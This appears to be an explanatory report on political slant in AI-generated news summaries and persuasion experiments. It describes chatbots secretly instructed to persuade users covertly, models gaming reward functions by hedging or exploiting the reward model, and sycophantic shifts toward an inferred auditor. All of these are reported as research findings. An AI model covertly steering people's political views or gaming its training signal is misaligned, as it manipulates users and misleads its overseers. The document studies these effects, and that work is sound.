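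This was a small experiment in an artificial setting. According to a review on the site CHI 2026 map, it used six threads with comments written by GPT-4.5, and all the participants were American. The review also reports that the summaries didn't significantly affect people's willingness to join in. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, did find less engagement, though the comments people wrote were better.

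The percentage result is relevant to news because articles often report polls. One of the supporters' facts in Ashby was that 64% of residents favour the increase. That figure doesn't show whether the increase is wise, but a summary that includes it might persuade more readers than one that mentions the rents.

### Rewritten articles and headlines

Other researchers have used language models to rewrite news and then measured whether readers trust it. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) made four versions of real political articles by combining neutral or extreme language with balanced or one-sided framing. Forty-five Americans read each version, and another 45 people read the original.

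Extreme language made readers feel worse and trust the article less. Balanced articles in extreme language seemed especially biased, probably because partisans on each side noticed the attacks on their own side. But the paper is inconsistent about whether language or framing mattered more. The abstract emphasizes the harm from extreme language, but according to the introduction, language had little effect and framing had more. With 45 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more between two versions, so it can't show which mattered more.

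Feroz and Kunst separated the effects of wording and framing more clearly. They took ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from the liberal outlet MSNBC, choosing the ones that conservatives trusted least. One headline called an executive order Trump's "new attack on the Civil Rights Act" and "a license to discriminate". In the first study, OpenAI's o3-mini model replaced the strongest words with milder ones, so that "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission". The 176 Republican participants trusted the new headlines only 0.05 points more on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

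In the second study, the model could also change the framing. It now described the order as "viewed as permitting discrimination", which presents the writer's accusation as somebody's opinion. Conservatives' trust rose by 0.37 points, and they were more willing to consider the writer's perspective. Liberals didn't object to the changes, and their trust rose slightly too.

However, the rewritten headlines weren't neutral. The instruction was to use a "conservative communication style", and conservative raters who compared the two versions said in 38% of their judgements that a factual claim had changed. Some of the extra trust may have come from headlines that claimed less.

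Readers can trust a headline without agreeing with it. Greater trust might make a calm, one-sided summary more persuasive than the angry column it summarizes, but Feroz and Kunst didn't measure readers' policy opinions.

They also ran both studies on simulated readers, by giving language models the age, race, attitudes and other details of the real participants. The milder words changed the responses of all six models, though they had no effect on real Republicans. Researchers therefore can't save money by asking a language model how a summary would affect people.

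### Chatbots that take a side

The largest effects come from conversations. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to GPT-3.5, which was secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. After talking to the liberal one, Republicans cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

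Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between the biased and neutral chatbots in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority. The chatbots differed in what they emphasised, which is relevant to summaries. The conservative chatbot talked more about security and safety, and the liberal one more about fairness. About half of the people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but their opinions seemed to shift as much as those of people who didn't.

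Since then, Chen, Kalla and Le found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) that newer models persuade people better than standard campaign advertisements do. But in most such experiments, researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them, and few people use chatbots that way at home.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 voters from California, Florida and South Dakota who had already used a chatbot the researchers built for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group used an ordinary version, while another used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody) whenever the subject could come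 up naturally. A third group used the ordinary version for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them.

The covert arguments changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that the chatbot rarely found an opening. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never encountered the subject at all. But even those who did hardly moved. On the researchers' full measure of opinion, the average effect was 0.034 standard deviations, and being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. The effect on people who heard it because of the experiment was therefore about

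0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were short, at a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Nor did they seem to add up over time. The people whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further.

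Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that more closely resembles slanted news. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a positive view and others a balanced account of the pros and cons. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

### Reading a summary and talking to a chatbot

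The experiments used different topics and questions, so these figures are only roughly comparable:

| What people read or used | Compared with | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Default history summaries (Shu and colleagues) | Wikipedia text | 0.14 |
| Liberal history summaries (Shu and colleagues) | Wikipedia text | 0.28 |
| One-sided search summaries (Xu and colleagues) | No summary | 0.25–0.27 |
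| Chatbot positive about social media (Velez and colleagues) | Balanced chatbot | 0.17 |
| Eight weeks of covert arguments (Velez and colleagues) | Ordinary chatbot | 0.03 |
| One open argument (Velez and colleagues) | Chat on another topic | 0.36 |

A news summary is less persuasive than an open conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot can find out why someone opposes basic income and answer each objection, while every reader of a summary gets the same short text. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* describes research in which slanted suggestions from an interactive writing assistant changed people's attitudes more than similar suggestions read as plain text.

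Plain text can still persuade people. In an experiment reported in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026), written messages moved Americans' views of public policies by almost 10 points. But those messages were written to persuade, and a default summary usually isn't. It may repeat an article's arguments, but it normally attributes them to someone.

The covert chatbot is also a poor model for summaries, and results from it probably understate how much summaries can influence readers. It was helping users with something else and could bring up basic income only when the conversation allowed. A reader who asks for a summary of a political article has already chosen the subject, and every sentence is about it, so slant can appear anywhere in the summary.

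On the other hand, the covert chatbot opposed whatever each person believed, so nearly everyone's opinion could shift toward its position. A left-leaning summary has the same slant for all its readers, including those who already agree with it. Fisher and colleagues found that a conservative chatbot had no significant effect on Republicans' views of conservative policies, probably because they already supported those policies.

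Even a slanted summary could also leave readers less convinced than they would have been, if it replaces a long partisan article. This is quite likely with browser summaries, which Xia and colleagues found often soften an article's leaning. If readers would otherwise have seen only the headline, or nothing, the summary adds whatever slant it has. An experiment that compares a summary with no summary can't distinguish these cases.

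### The missing experiment

No published experiment yet seems to compare the political opinions of people who read an AI summary of a news article with those of people who read the article itself. The nearest equivalents concern purchases and financial news. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading a human-written text. LeCompte describes a study that tested how well business students remembered financial news with and without an AI summary.

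The political version would be fairly simple. Researchers would choose articles on policy disputes, half slanted to the left and half to the right, and ask Democrats and Republicans for their opinions a week in advance. Each person would then read one of four things: the article, a default AI summary, a journalist's summary of the same length, or an article about something else. Let *A*, *S* and *J* be the average shifts towards the article's side among people who read the article, the AI summary and the journalist's summary, each measured against the group that read something else. Then

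effect of replacing the article with the AI summary = *S* − *A*

effect of using the model instead of a journalist = *S* − *J*.

Suppose the left-leaning articles move readers 4 points to the left, the journalists' summaries move them 2 points and the AI summaries move them 3. The AI summaries are less persuasive than the articles (*S* − *A* = −1) but more persuasive than the journalists' summaries (*S* − *J* = +1). If the AI summaries of right-leaning articles were also 1 point more persuasive than the journalists', replacing the journalists' summaries with AI ones would make both sides' news more persuasive. If they were 1 point less persuasive, the replacement would shift readers to the left.

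The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

people in each group = 15.7 / *d*².

A study would need about 800 people in each group to detect an effect as large as the one Shu and colleagues found (0.14), and about 13,600 to detect one as small as the covert chatbot's (0.034). Asking for opinions beforehand would greatly reduce these numbers, because researchers could then measure how much each person's opinion changed. Judging by the margin of error that Velez and colleagues achieved, it would cut the 13,600 to about 2,800.

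Researchers should ask readers the same opinion questions again a few weeks later, since a shift that fades within days matters little. They should also let some people choose between the article and the summary. Many who choose the summary would never have read the article, so they should be compared with people who read neither.

### Small effects on many readers

One argument for not worrying much is that a default summary is a weak form of persuasion, and even stronger forms have modest effects. Most of the experiments measured opinions right after people read a text, often on subjects they had barely thought about. Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to shift. According to PsyPost, a six-minute conversation with a chatbot moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. The open argument about basic income moved people by the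 equivalent of about 12 points on that scale.

People also hear other frames. Someone who reads the second Ashby summary in the morning may hear a colleague talk about the raises at lunch. If a company slanted its summaries more to increase their effect, readers might notice. Even with the restrained covert chatbot, people were slightly more likely to feel it was biased and less willing to recommend it.

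A shift too small for anyone to notice could still decide an election. Suppose 5 million people vote in a state, one in five of them regularly reads AI news summaries, and a consistent slant moves 1% of those readers from one candidate to the other. Those 10,000 switched votes would change the margin by 20,000. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 12,000 votes out of 5 million. Velez and colleagues accept that effects as small as those they found could matter in a close election.

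Evidence from older media gives this argument some support. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. But people may watch Fox for hours a day, and it is much more slanted than a typical browser summary.

A member of the team behind the history experiment says in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that small effects could also compound for somebody who often asks chatbots for facts. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, simulated people who use a language model to edit their social media posts about abortion. The model made the posts slightly more favourable to abortion, and the more people used it, the further the network's average opinion moved that way.

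That simulation assumes that people adjust their opinions to the posts they see, which is much of what needs to be proved. Velez and colleagues studied real people and saw no clear sign of growth over eight weeks, but they didn't study whether people passed the arguments on to friends, so the two results don't directly conflict.

We also can't count on readers to correct for a slant they know about. Recognising a chatbot's bias didn't seem to protect people in Fisher and colleagues' experiment, and warnings about the biased writing assistant didn't help either. In the experiment that Hedrih describes, labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive.

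The main weakness of the election calculation is that it assumes a consistent slant. The 1% applies only if the summaries keep pushing the same readers the same way. In the browser audit, summarising hardly changed the overall balance between the parties. The danger would be greater if one company's summariser dominated the market and consistently leaned one way, because its readers would have no differently slanted summary to offset it. Readers who change their opinion about a minimum wage also may not change their vote.

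If summaries soften partisan articles enough to make them even slightly less persuasive, and millions of people read the summaries instead, they could reduce the influence of partisan news by as much as a consistent slant would increase it.

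## Whether training and prompting can reduce slant

A developer whose summariser produces politically slanted summaries can retrain it, give it better instructions or change what readers see around the summary. The slant may have come from training, even though retraining seems the most thorough option. Chatbots learn what a good answer looks like partly from people's choices between answers, and those people have political opinions.

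### How raters' preferences become a slant

Stiennon and colleagues showed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that this method works well for summaries. People compared two summaries of the same Reddit post and chose the better one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives higher scores to the kind of summary people chose, and then trained the summariser to score highly. People preferred its summaries to those the posters had written themselves, and it also did well on news articles.

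Suppose raters compare two accurate summaries of the Ashby vote that differ only in framing. One opens with the raises, the other opens with the job losses, and 60% of raters prefer the first. Reward models usually assume that the scores *r* of two texts A and B determine how often people prefer A:

share preferring A = exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B))

To match the raters, the gap between the two scores has to be

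*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.

Developers don't let the summariser chase a high score without limit, because it would drift into odd text that happens to fool the reward model. They penalise it for moving away from the original model, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best summariser under this penalty writes each summary with a probability proportional to

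original probability × exp(*r* / β).

If the original model wrote the two summaries equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become exp(0.405 / 0.1), or about 58 to 1. The summariser then opens with the raises 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters wanted the opposite. The table gives results for other preferences and penalties.

| Raters who prefer the raises first | Summaries with the raises first, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
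|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

The 98% figure assumes that the reward model fits the raters perfectly, that training reaches the theoretical best and that only two summaries are possible, so it isn't a forecast. Real training usually stops earlier, and real summaries also differ in accuracy and clarity, which can keep the reward model from learning a mild preference about framing. But whenever β is below 1, training exaggerates any consistent preference the reward model has learned.

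The preference doesn't have to be political, since 31,000 raises may simply seem like bigger news than 1,200 lost jobs. Even if raters favour one side across many articles, each may honestly be choosing the summary they think is better. The data don't include the reasons for their choices.

### What reward models favour

There is some evidence that reward models lean left. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) gave three open reward models 13,855 pairs of short political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. GPT-3.5 had written the statements, with instructions to keep each pair similar in style and length. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the largest model had the largest gap.

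The lean varied a lot by topic. The study estimated that left-leaning statements scored about 1.37 higher on climate change and 0.60 higher on the minimum wage, while right-leaning ones scored about 0.13 higher on taxes. If these scores work like the ones in the Ashby example, a reward model would learn a gap of 0.60 from raters who chose the left-leaning statement 65% of the time.

Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models without using human raters' preferences. The models learned only to score true statements above false ones, from four datasets that included science questions and everyday facts. In 11 of 12 cases, the models still favoured left-leaning political statements. The researchers had removed the few political items from the datasets, and a check for telltale word patterns explained the result for only one of the four. They couldn't identify the cause. A developer who rewards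 only accuracy may therefore still produce a model with a political lean.

A later study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), found a different result in seven open reward models, including the largest of the earlier three. On questions from American opinion surveys, the models' preferences were closest to the views of Southerners with less formal education and further from those of people with strong political ideologies.

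Both results can be right. Fulay and colleagues checked only which of two statements scored higher. Elle turned the scores for all the possible answers into percentages and compared them with how a group of people had answered. A reward model that scores every answer about equally will look like a group whose members disagree, so a small, steady lean could show up in the first test but not the second. Neither study used summaries, which might reasonably include both statements in a pair.

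They also didn't train a language model on the scores to see whether the lean carried over. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) came closer in *From Constitutions to Control*. They built a reward out of 89 items, two of which measured how strongly an answer argued the liberal or the conservative case. They raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. They then picked the highest-scoring of several answers to each question and trained three open models on those answers. The more they shifted the weights, the more conservative the models' answers became, even on US political topics left out of the training.

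This shows that a developer can correct a lean but could easily overcorrect. Two of the three models could match or exceed the most liberal and the most conservative existing models in the comparison. Changing the weights shifts a model's lean but doesn't identify which setting is neutral.

Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether bias in raters' choices affects the trained model. They altered some of the choices to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models learned the stereotypes and applied them to film recommendations too. Models trained with the itemised reward changed little. The researchers didn't try this with political choices, but the first two steps of the Ashby example work the same way. Developers can also inspect an itemised reward. One of the rewards in the study favoured flattering the user, although the document it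 was based on discourages flattery, and the researchers could see this and reverse it.

### Asking for a balanced summary

An instruction is much cheaper than retraining. *When Bigger Isn't Better* tests several on multi-source summaries of 181 events, using American news articles from left, centre and right outlets. It first checks whether a developer could simply use a bigger model. These are the results for a middle-sized model and the largest one in each family:

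| Measure | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the largest and smallest political shares (lower is better) | 0.481 | 0.578 | 0.590 | 0.613 | 0.553 | 0.496 |
| Distance from the sources' political mix (lower is better) | 0.540 | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.470 | 0.589 |
| Share of neutral sentences (higher is better) | 0.489 | 0.452 | 0.441 | 0.417 | 0.411 | 0.533 |
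| Share of the sources' named people, places and organisations kept (higher is better) | 0.103 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.093 | 0.080 |
| Change in attitude toward the main names (lower is better) | 0.287 | 0.296 | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.297 |

The middle-sized model did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny. Being larger clearly didn't make models fairer here, but middle-sized models weren't always best either, since Gemma 12B was the worst of the four Gemma models at matching the sources' political mix. The study also gives each article its outlet's rating, which mislabels many articles.

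The researchers then tried four instructions on the middle-sized models: an explanation of how to summarise fairly, a request to act as a fair summariser, step-by-step guidelines, and a list of each publisher's political leaning. The step-by-step guidelines gave the most consistent improvement. The others helped some models on some measures and hurt on others. Listing the publishers' leanings generally made the summaries worse, which is less surprising given how much an outlet's name can sway a model. Hiding the names might work better, and would be simpler than the prompt optimisation that Park and Kim tried against this bias.

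In all three families, the instructions also led the summaries to name fewer of the people and organisations in the articles. For instance, a model could write of Ashby that "supporters and critics disagree about the effect on jobs", which is balanced but doesn't mention the budget office or its forecast.

The summaries' attitude toward people in the news hardly changed under any instruction. The study suggests that such attitudes are too deeply embedded in a model for a prompt to change. A simpler explanation is that short summaries can't score well on this measure. Suppose half of the articles' mentions of a mayor are negative and half are neutral. A summary with room for one mention can include only a negative or a neutral one. Either way, it misses the articles' mix by the same amount, so no instruction can help. The measure probably can't distinguish this problem from real bias.

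Instructions can also reduce one fault while worsening another. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* tested models with matching requests about opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. One score measured whether the model's rhetoric was equally warm or sceptical about both, and a second measured whether it helped. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instruction that Anthropic uses on its website, the first score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%. The model became fairer mainly by doing less of what people asked, so the second score fell from 64.3% to 52.4% and the average of the two barely changed.

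Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that many models can take a more neutral stance when prompted to, and that more users trust the result. But if a neutral summary is vague, readers who trust it may not know what it left out.

### Choosing among several drafts

A developer can generate several summaries and keep the best, which researchers call reranking. Ri and colleagues tried reranking on their one-sentence summaries of each side's case. A small Llama model wrote nine versions, and another model scored each for how many of that side's points it covered and whether it added points the side hadn't made. They then trained the Llama model to prefer its own high-scoring summaries to its low-scoring ones.

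Human readers then counted the points in the summaries:

| Method | Points included | Points left out | Points wrongly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Several copies of the model debate | 1.37 | 2.97 | 0.74 |
| Model criticises and revises its own draft | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
| Best of nine | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Training on its own best summaries | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

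Elaborate prompting did little, and adding debaters and rounds didn't close the gap in accuracy. Picking the best draft worked better, and training worked best. The score used to pick drafts also mattered, since selecting them by word overlap made the results worse.

None of these scores measures slant, but a developer could rerank for balance by choosing the draft that keeps the most equal shares of each side's facts. If a summariser chose four of the Ashby facts at random, at least one of nine drafts would be evenly split 99.8% of the time. But models rank facts quite consistently, and if only 5% of a model's drafts were balanced, nine drafts would include a balanced one 37% of the time. Reranking therefore helps least with summarisers that rarely write balanced drafts, and training on those rare drafts may be the only way to make them common.

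The judge model also has to be good at recognising fair summaries. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, the largest model in each family picked the summary it judged fairest from those written by other models in that family. This made Llama's summaries more equal in their treatment of left, centre and right, changed Qwen's very little and made Gemma's worse on most measures.

### Detecting a slant and undoing it

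An editor model could find and remove the slant in a finished text. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, tested whether current models can do this, using articles with known slant. A model made nine altered versions of each of 60 news articles, 540 in all. Some versions had more loaded wording, some changed which person or group appeared as the main actor, and some changed the order of the information. The facts stayed the same, and the model recorded every edit. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models then had to describe the framing in each version and rewrite the article with as little of it as possible, without seeing the original.

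The rewrites kept most of the facts but also nearly all of the framing. These are the shares of edits that each model undid:

| Type of edit | DeepSeek | Qwen | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded wording | 4.7% | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Main actor | 6.1% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Order of information | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

Even when a model had correctly named both the type of framing and its direction, it undid only 75 of 1,052 edits (7.1%). The rate was 4.9% in the other cases, so recognising the framing helped slightly. Letting the models reason at length before answering made no consistent difference.

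The test can be too harsh about order, because someone who sees only the Ashby article that opens with the job losses can't know that the original opened with the raises. The original may not have been neutral either, so a rewrite could be fair and still get no credit because it didn't restore the old order. The test is fairer for loaded wording, which an editor should be able to spot without the original, and the models left more than nine in ten of the edits that added it in place.

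False alarms are a bigger worry for automatic correction. Kimi was the best at identifying the framing, but it also reported a problem in 75% of the unaltered articles, compared with 25% for Qwen and 17% for DeepSeek. A newsroom that let a model like Kimi edit everything would rewrite many articles that had nothing wrong with them. If the false alarms fell more often on one party's language, the edits would add a slant.

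### Training a model to treat both sides alike

P^3SUM and NeuS built a political standard into the summariser, which required a definition of a text's leaning or of neutral wording. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* instead rewards a model for treating opposing subjects alike. The researchers noticed two ways a model could game this reward. It can hedge everything, which is even-handed but useless, or enthusiastically argue whatever each user wants, which is helpful but leaves the difference in rhetoric intact.

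Their training therefore used two kinds of request. On one, the model earned a reward for being helpful. On the other, the reward was roughly

reward = balance × helpfulness,

so a perfectly balanced answer that says nothing earns zero. "The council voted on wages, and opinions differ" would fail on this rule.

The researchers applied this to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with about 1,000 training requests. Its score for balanced rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the large commercial models they tested reached 47.4% and 87.6%. One model judged the answers during training and a different one judged the final test, which makes it less likely that Qwen had only learned to produce answers that the first model scores highly.

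The method's main weakness is its definition of balance. For each topic, a model writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and the judge gives the highest reward to answers midway between them. Models may exaggerate when they imitate conservatives, which was also a problem for the polarization index. On a scale where 0 is neutral, if the left-leaning example is at −2 and the right-leaning one is at +4, the midpoint is +1, and training towards it would create a conservative slant. The researchers checked their examples for this asymmetry, but acknowledge that any that remained would affect the trained model.

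On a scale of policy preferences where Bernie Sanders scores −11.4 and Donald Trump 9.7, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0. That is still on the left, so there is no sign that the training overshot. But the training and the test both used requests such as "argue that" and "tell me how", and none asked the model to summarise an article, so what it learned may not carry over to summaries.

### What companies and the US government ask for

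OpenAI tests its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scores the answers from 0 to 1 for bias. It checks for political opinions that the tested model expresses as its own, language that escalates or dismisses the user's view, unjustified refusals, and emphasis on one legitimate perspective over another. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any political bias.

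That percentage covers all answers, including recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of how often political answers are biased. Asymmetric coverage is the part most relevant to summaries, but the rule doesn't apply when the user asked for a one-sided explanation. It isn't clear whether asking for a summary of a partisan column counts as such a request. OpenAI also excluded web search from the evaluation, although many people use it to get news from ChatGPT.

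Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether models give equally good help with 1,350 pairs of requests written from opposing political perspectives. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, an apparent conflict of interest, but the model's grades agreed with GPT-5's on 92% of a sample. Human raters in a similar test agreed with one another only 85% of the time.

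Anthropic also trains Claude towards written character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. This goal is sensible when a chatbot gives its own account of an issue, but ambiguous when it summarizes a conservative column.

Researchers reran Anthropic's test in 2026 for the study of consistency training. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91% and Grok 4.3 53%. The researchers' retrained Qwen model reached 98%, up from 82%. Their setup differed from Anthropic's, which may explain part of Grok's fall from 96%. Neither company's evaluation describes a news-summary task, and the researchers didn't add one. Anthropic names seven of its nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes.

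In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers shouldn't intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to get documentation from the companies, along with a way for users to report bad outputs.

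The word "intentionally" leaves a large gap, because slant can be unintended. In the Ashby calculation, nobody at the company intended any slant, but the summariser still opened with the raises 98% of the time. Neither document sets a test for slant in summaries, so an agency that uses a model to summarise the day's news for its staff would have to design its own. The rules also cover only what the federal government buys, though they may affect other customers because companies may not want to maintain a separate model for the government.

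### Changing the product instead

A browser company could help readers notice a slant without changing the model. The simplest way is a visible link to the source, but it helps only if people open it. A short list of omissions would take readers less effort. Under the first Ashby summary, the list might read "Also in the article: a plant's plan to leave the city, a survey on prices, a poll of residents." Readers would at least know that the article had more of the case against the increase than the summary included.

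Several summaries side by side would show readers that the facts allow more than one account. The summaries should be based on different articles or written by models from different families, because related models tend to leave out the same things.

Companies also offer tone settings. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes controls that change how ChatGPT communicates facts, but not the facts themselves. Such controls would be enough to remove "destroy" from a summary of the wage vote, but they wouldn't restore the omitted mention of the packaging plant.

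The great advantage of training over all of these is that it reaches readers who never click on anything. But its mistakes also reach everyone, and readers have no way to see them. Sources and omission lists leave the slant in place but make it easier to catch, and they don't require a company to decide where the political centre is. They seem a better first step while nobody can reliably measure the slant in a summary. A warning label would probably not help much, since warnings and labels did little to reduce persuasion in the experiments on readers.

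### How to tell whether a correction worked

Suppose a developer measures the coverage gap, the difference between the shares of each side's facts that a summary keeps, on articles about wages and guns. Positive numbers favour the left. The developer then tries three corrections, with these invented results:

| | Before | Correction A | Correction B | Correction C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage articles | +0.15 | +0.01 | +0.20 | −0.12 |
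| Gun articles | +0.15 | −0.01 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Average | +0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |

Only A works. B has a perfect average but is more slanted than the original on both topics. C has overshot and now favours the right, but a score that records only the size of the slant would show a 20% improvement. OpenAI's 30% reduction is this kind of figure, because its scale runs from unbiased to very biased and does not record which side the bias favours.

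The developer should therefore report the direction of any lean, separately for each topic and for left-leaning and right-leaning sources. It should also decide beforehand the largest lean it will accept, say 0.05 either way, and count the correction as successful only if the whole margin of error falls inside those limits. Correction A would pass with 1,000 articles like the Ashby one on each topic. With only 100, the margin would be wider than the limits, so even an average of exactly zero would not pass. Finding "no significant bias" in a small test is weak evidence that the correction worked, because such a test can easily miss a real lean.

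The summaries also have to remain useful. If they contain fewer facts or more errors than before, the model may have learned the shortcut of hedging. Someone also has to check the summaries' order and wording, which the coverage gap doesn't measure.

Tests for slant should use prompts that read like an ordinary reader's. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default on survey questions, but moved right when the person asking seemed to be a conservative Republican. That shift was eight times as large as the leftward shift for a progressive Democrat. A model could therefore seem corrected when the tester appears conservative, yet answer everyone else as before. Repeating the test with no political clues about the tester, and then with clues from each side, would reveal this.

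Some of the test articles should cover topics that were not used in the correction, because Gaebler and colleagues found that a change in political lean spread to topics outside the training. This spread helps if the original slant was the same on every topic. If it wasn't, correcting left-leaning summaries of immigration news could push previously balanced summaries of tax news to the right.
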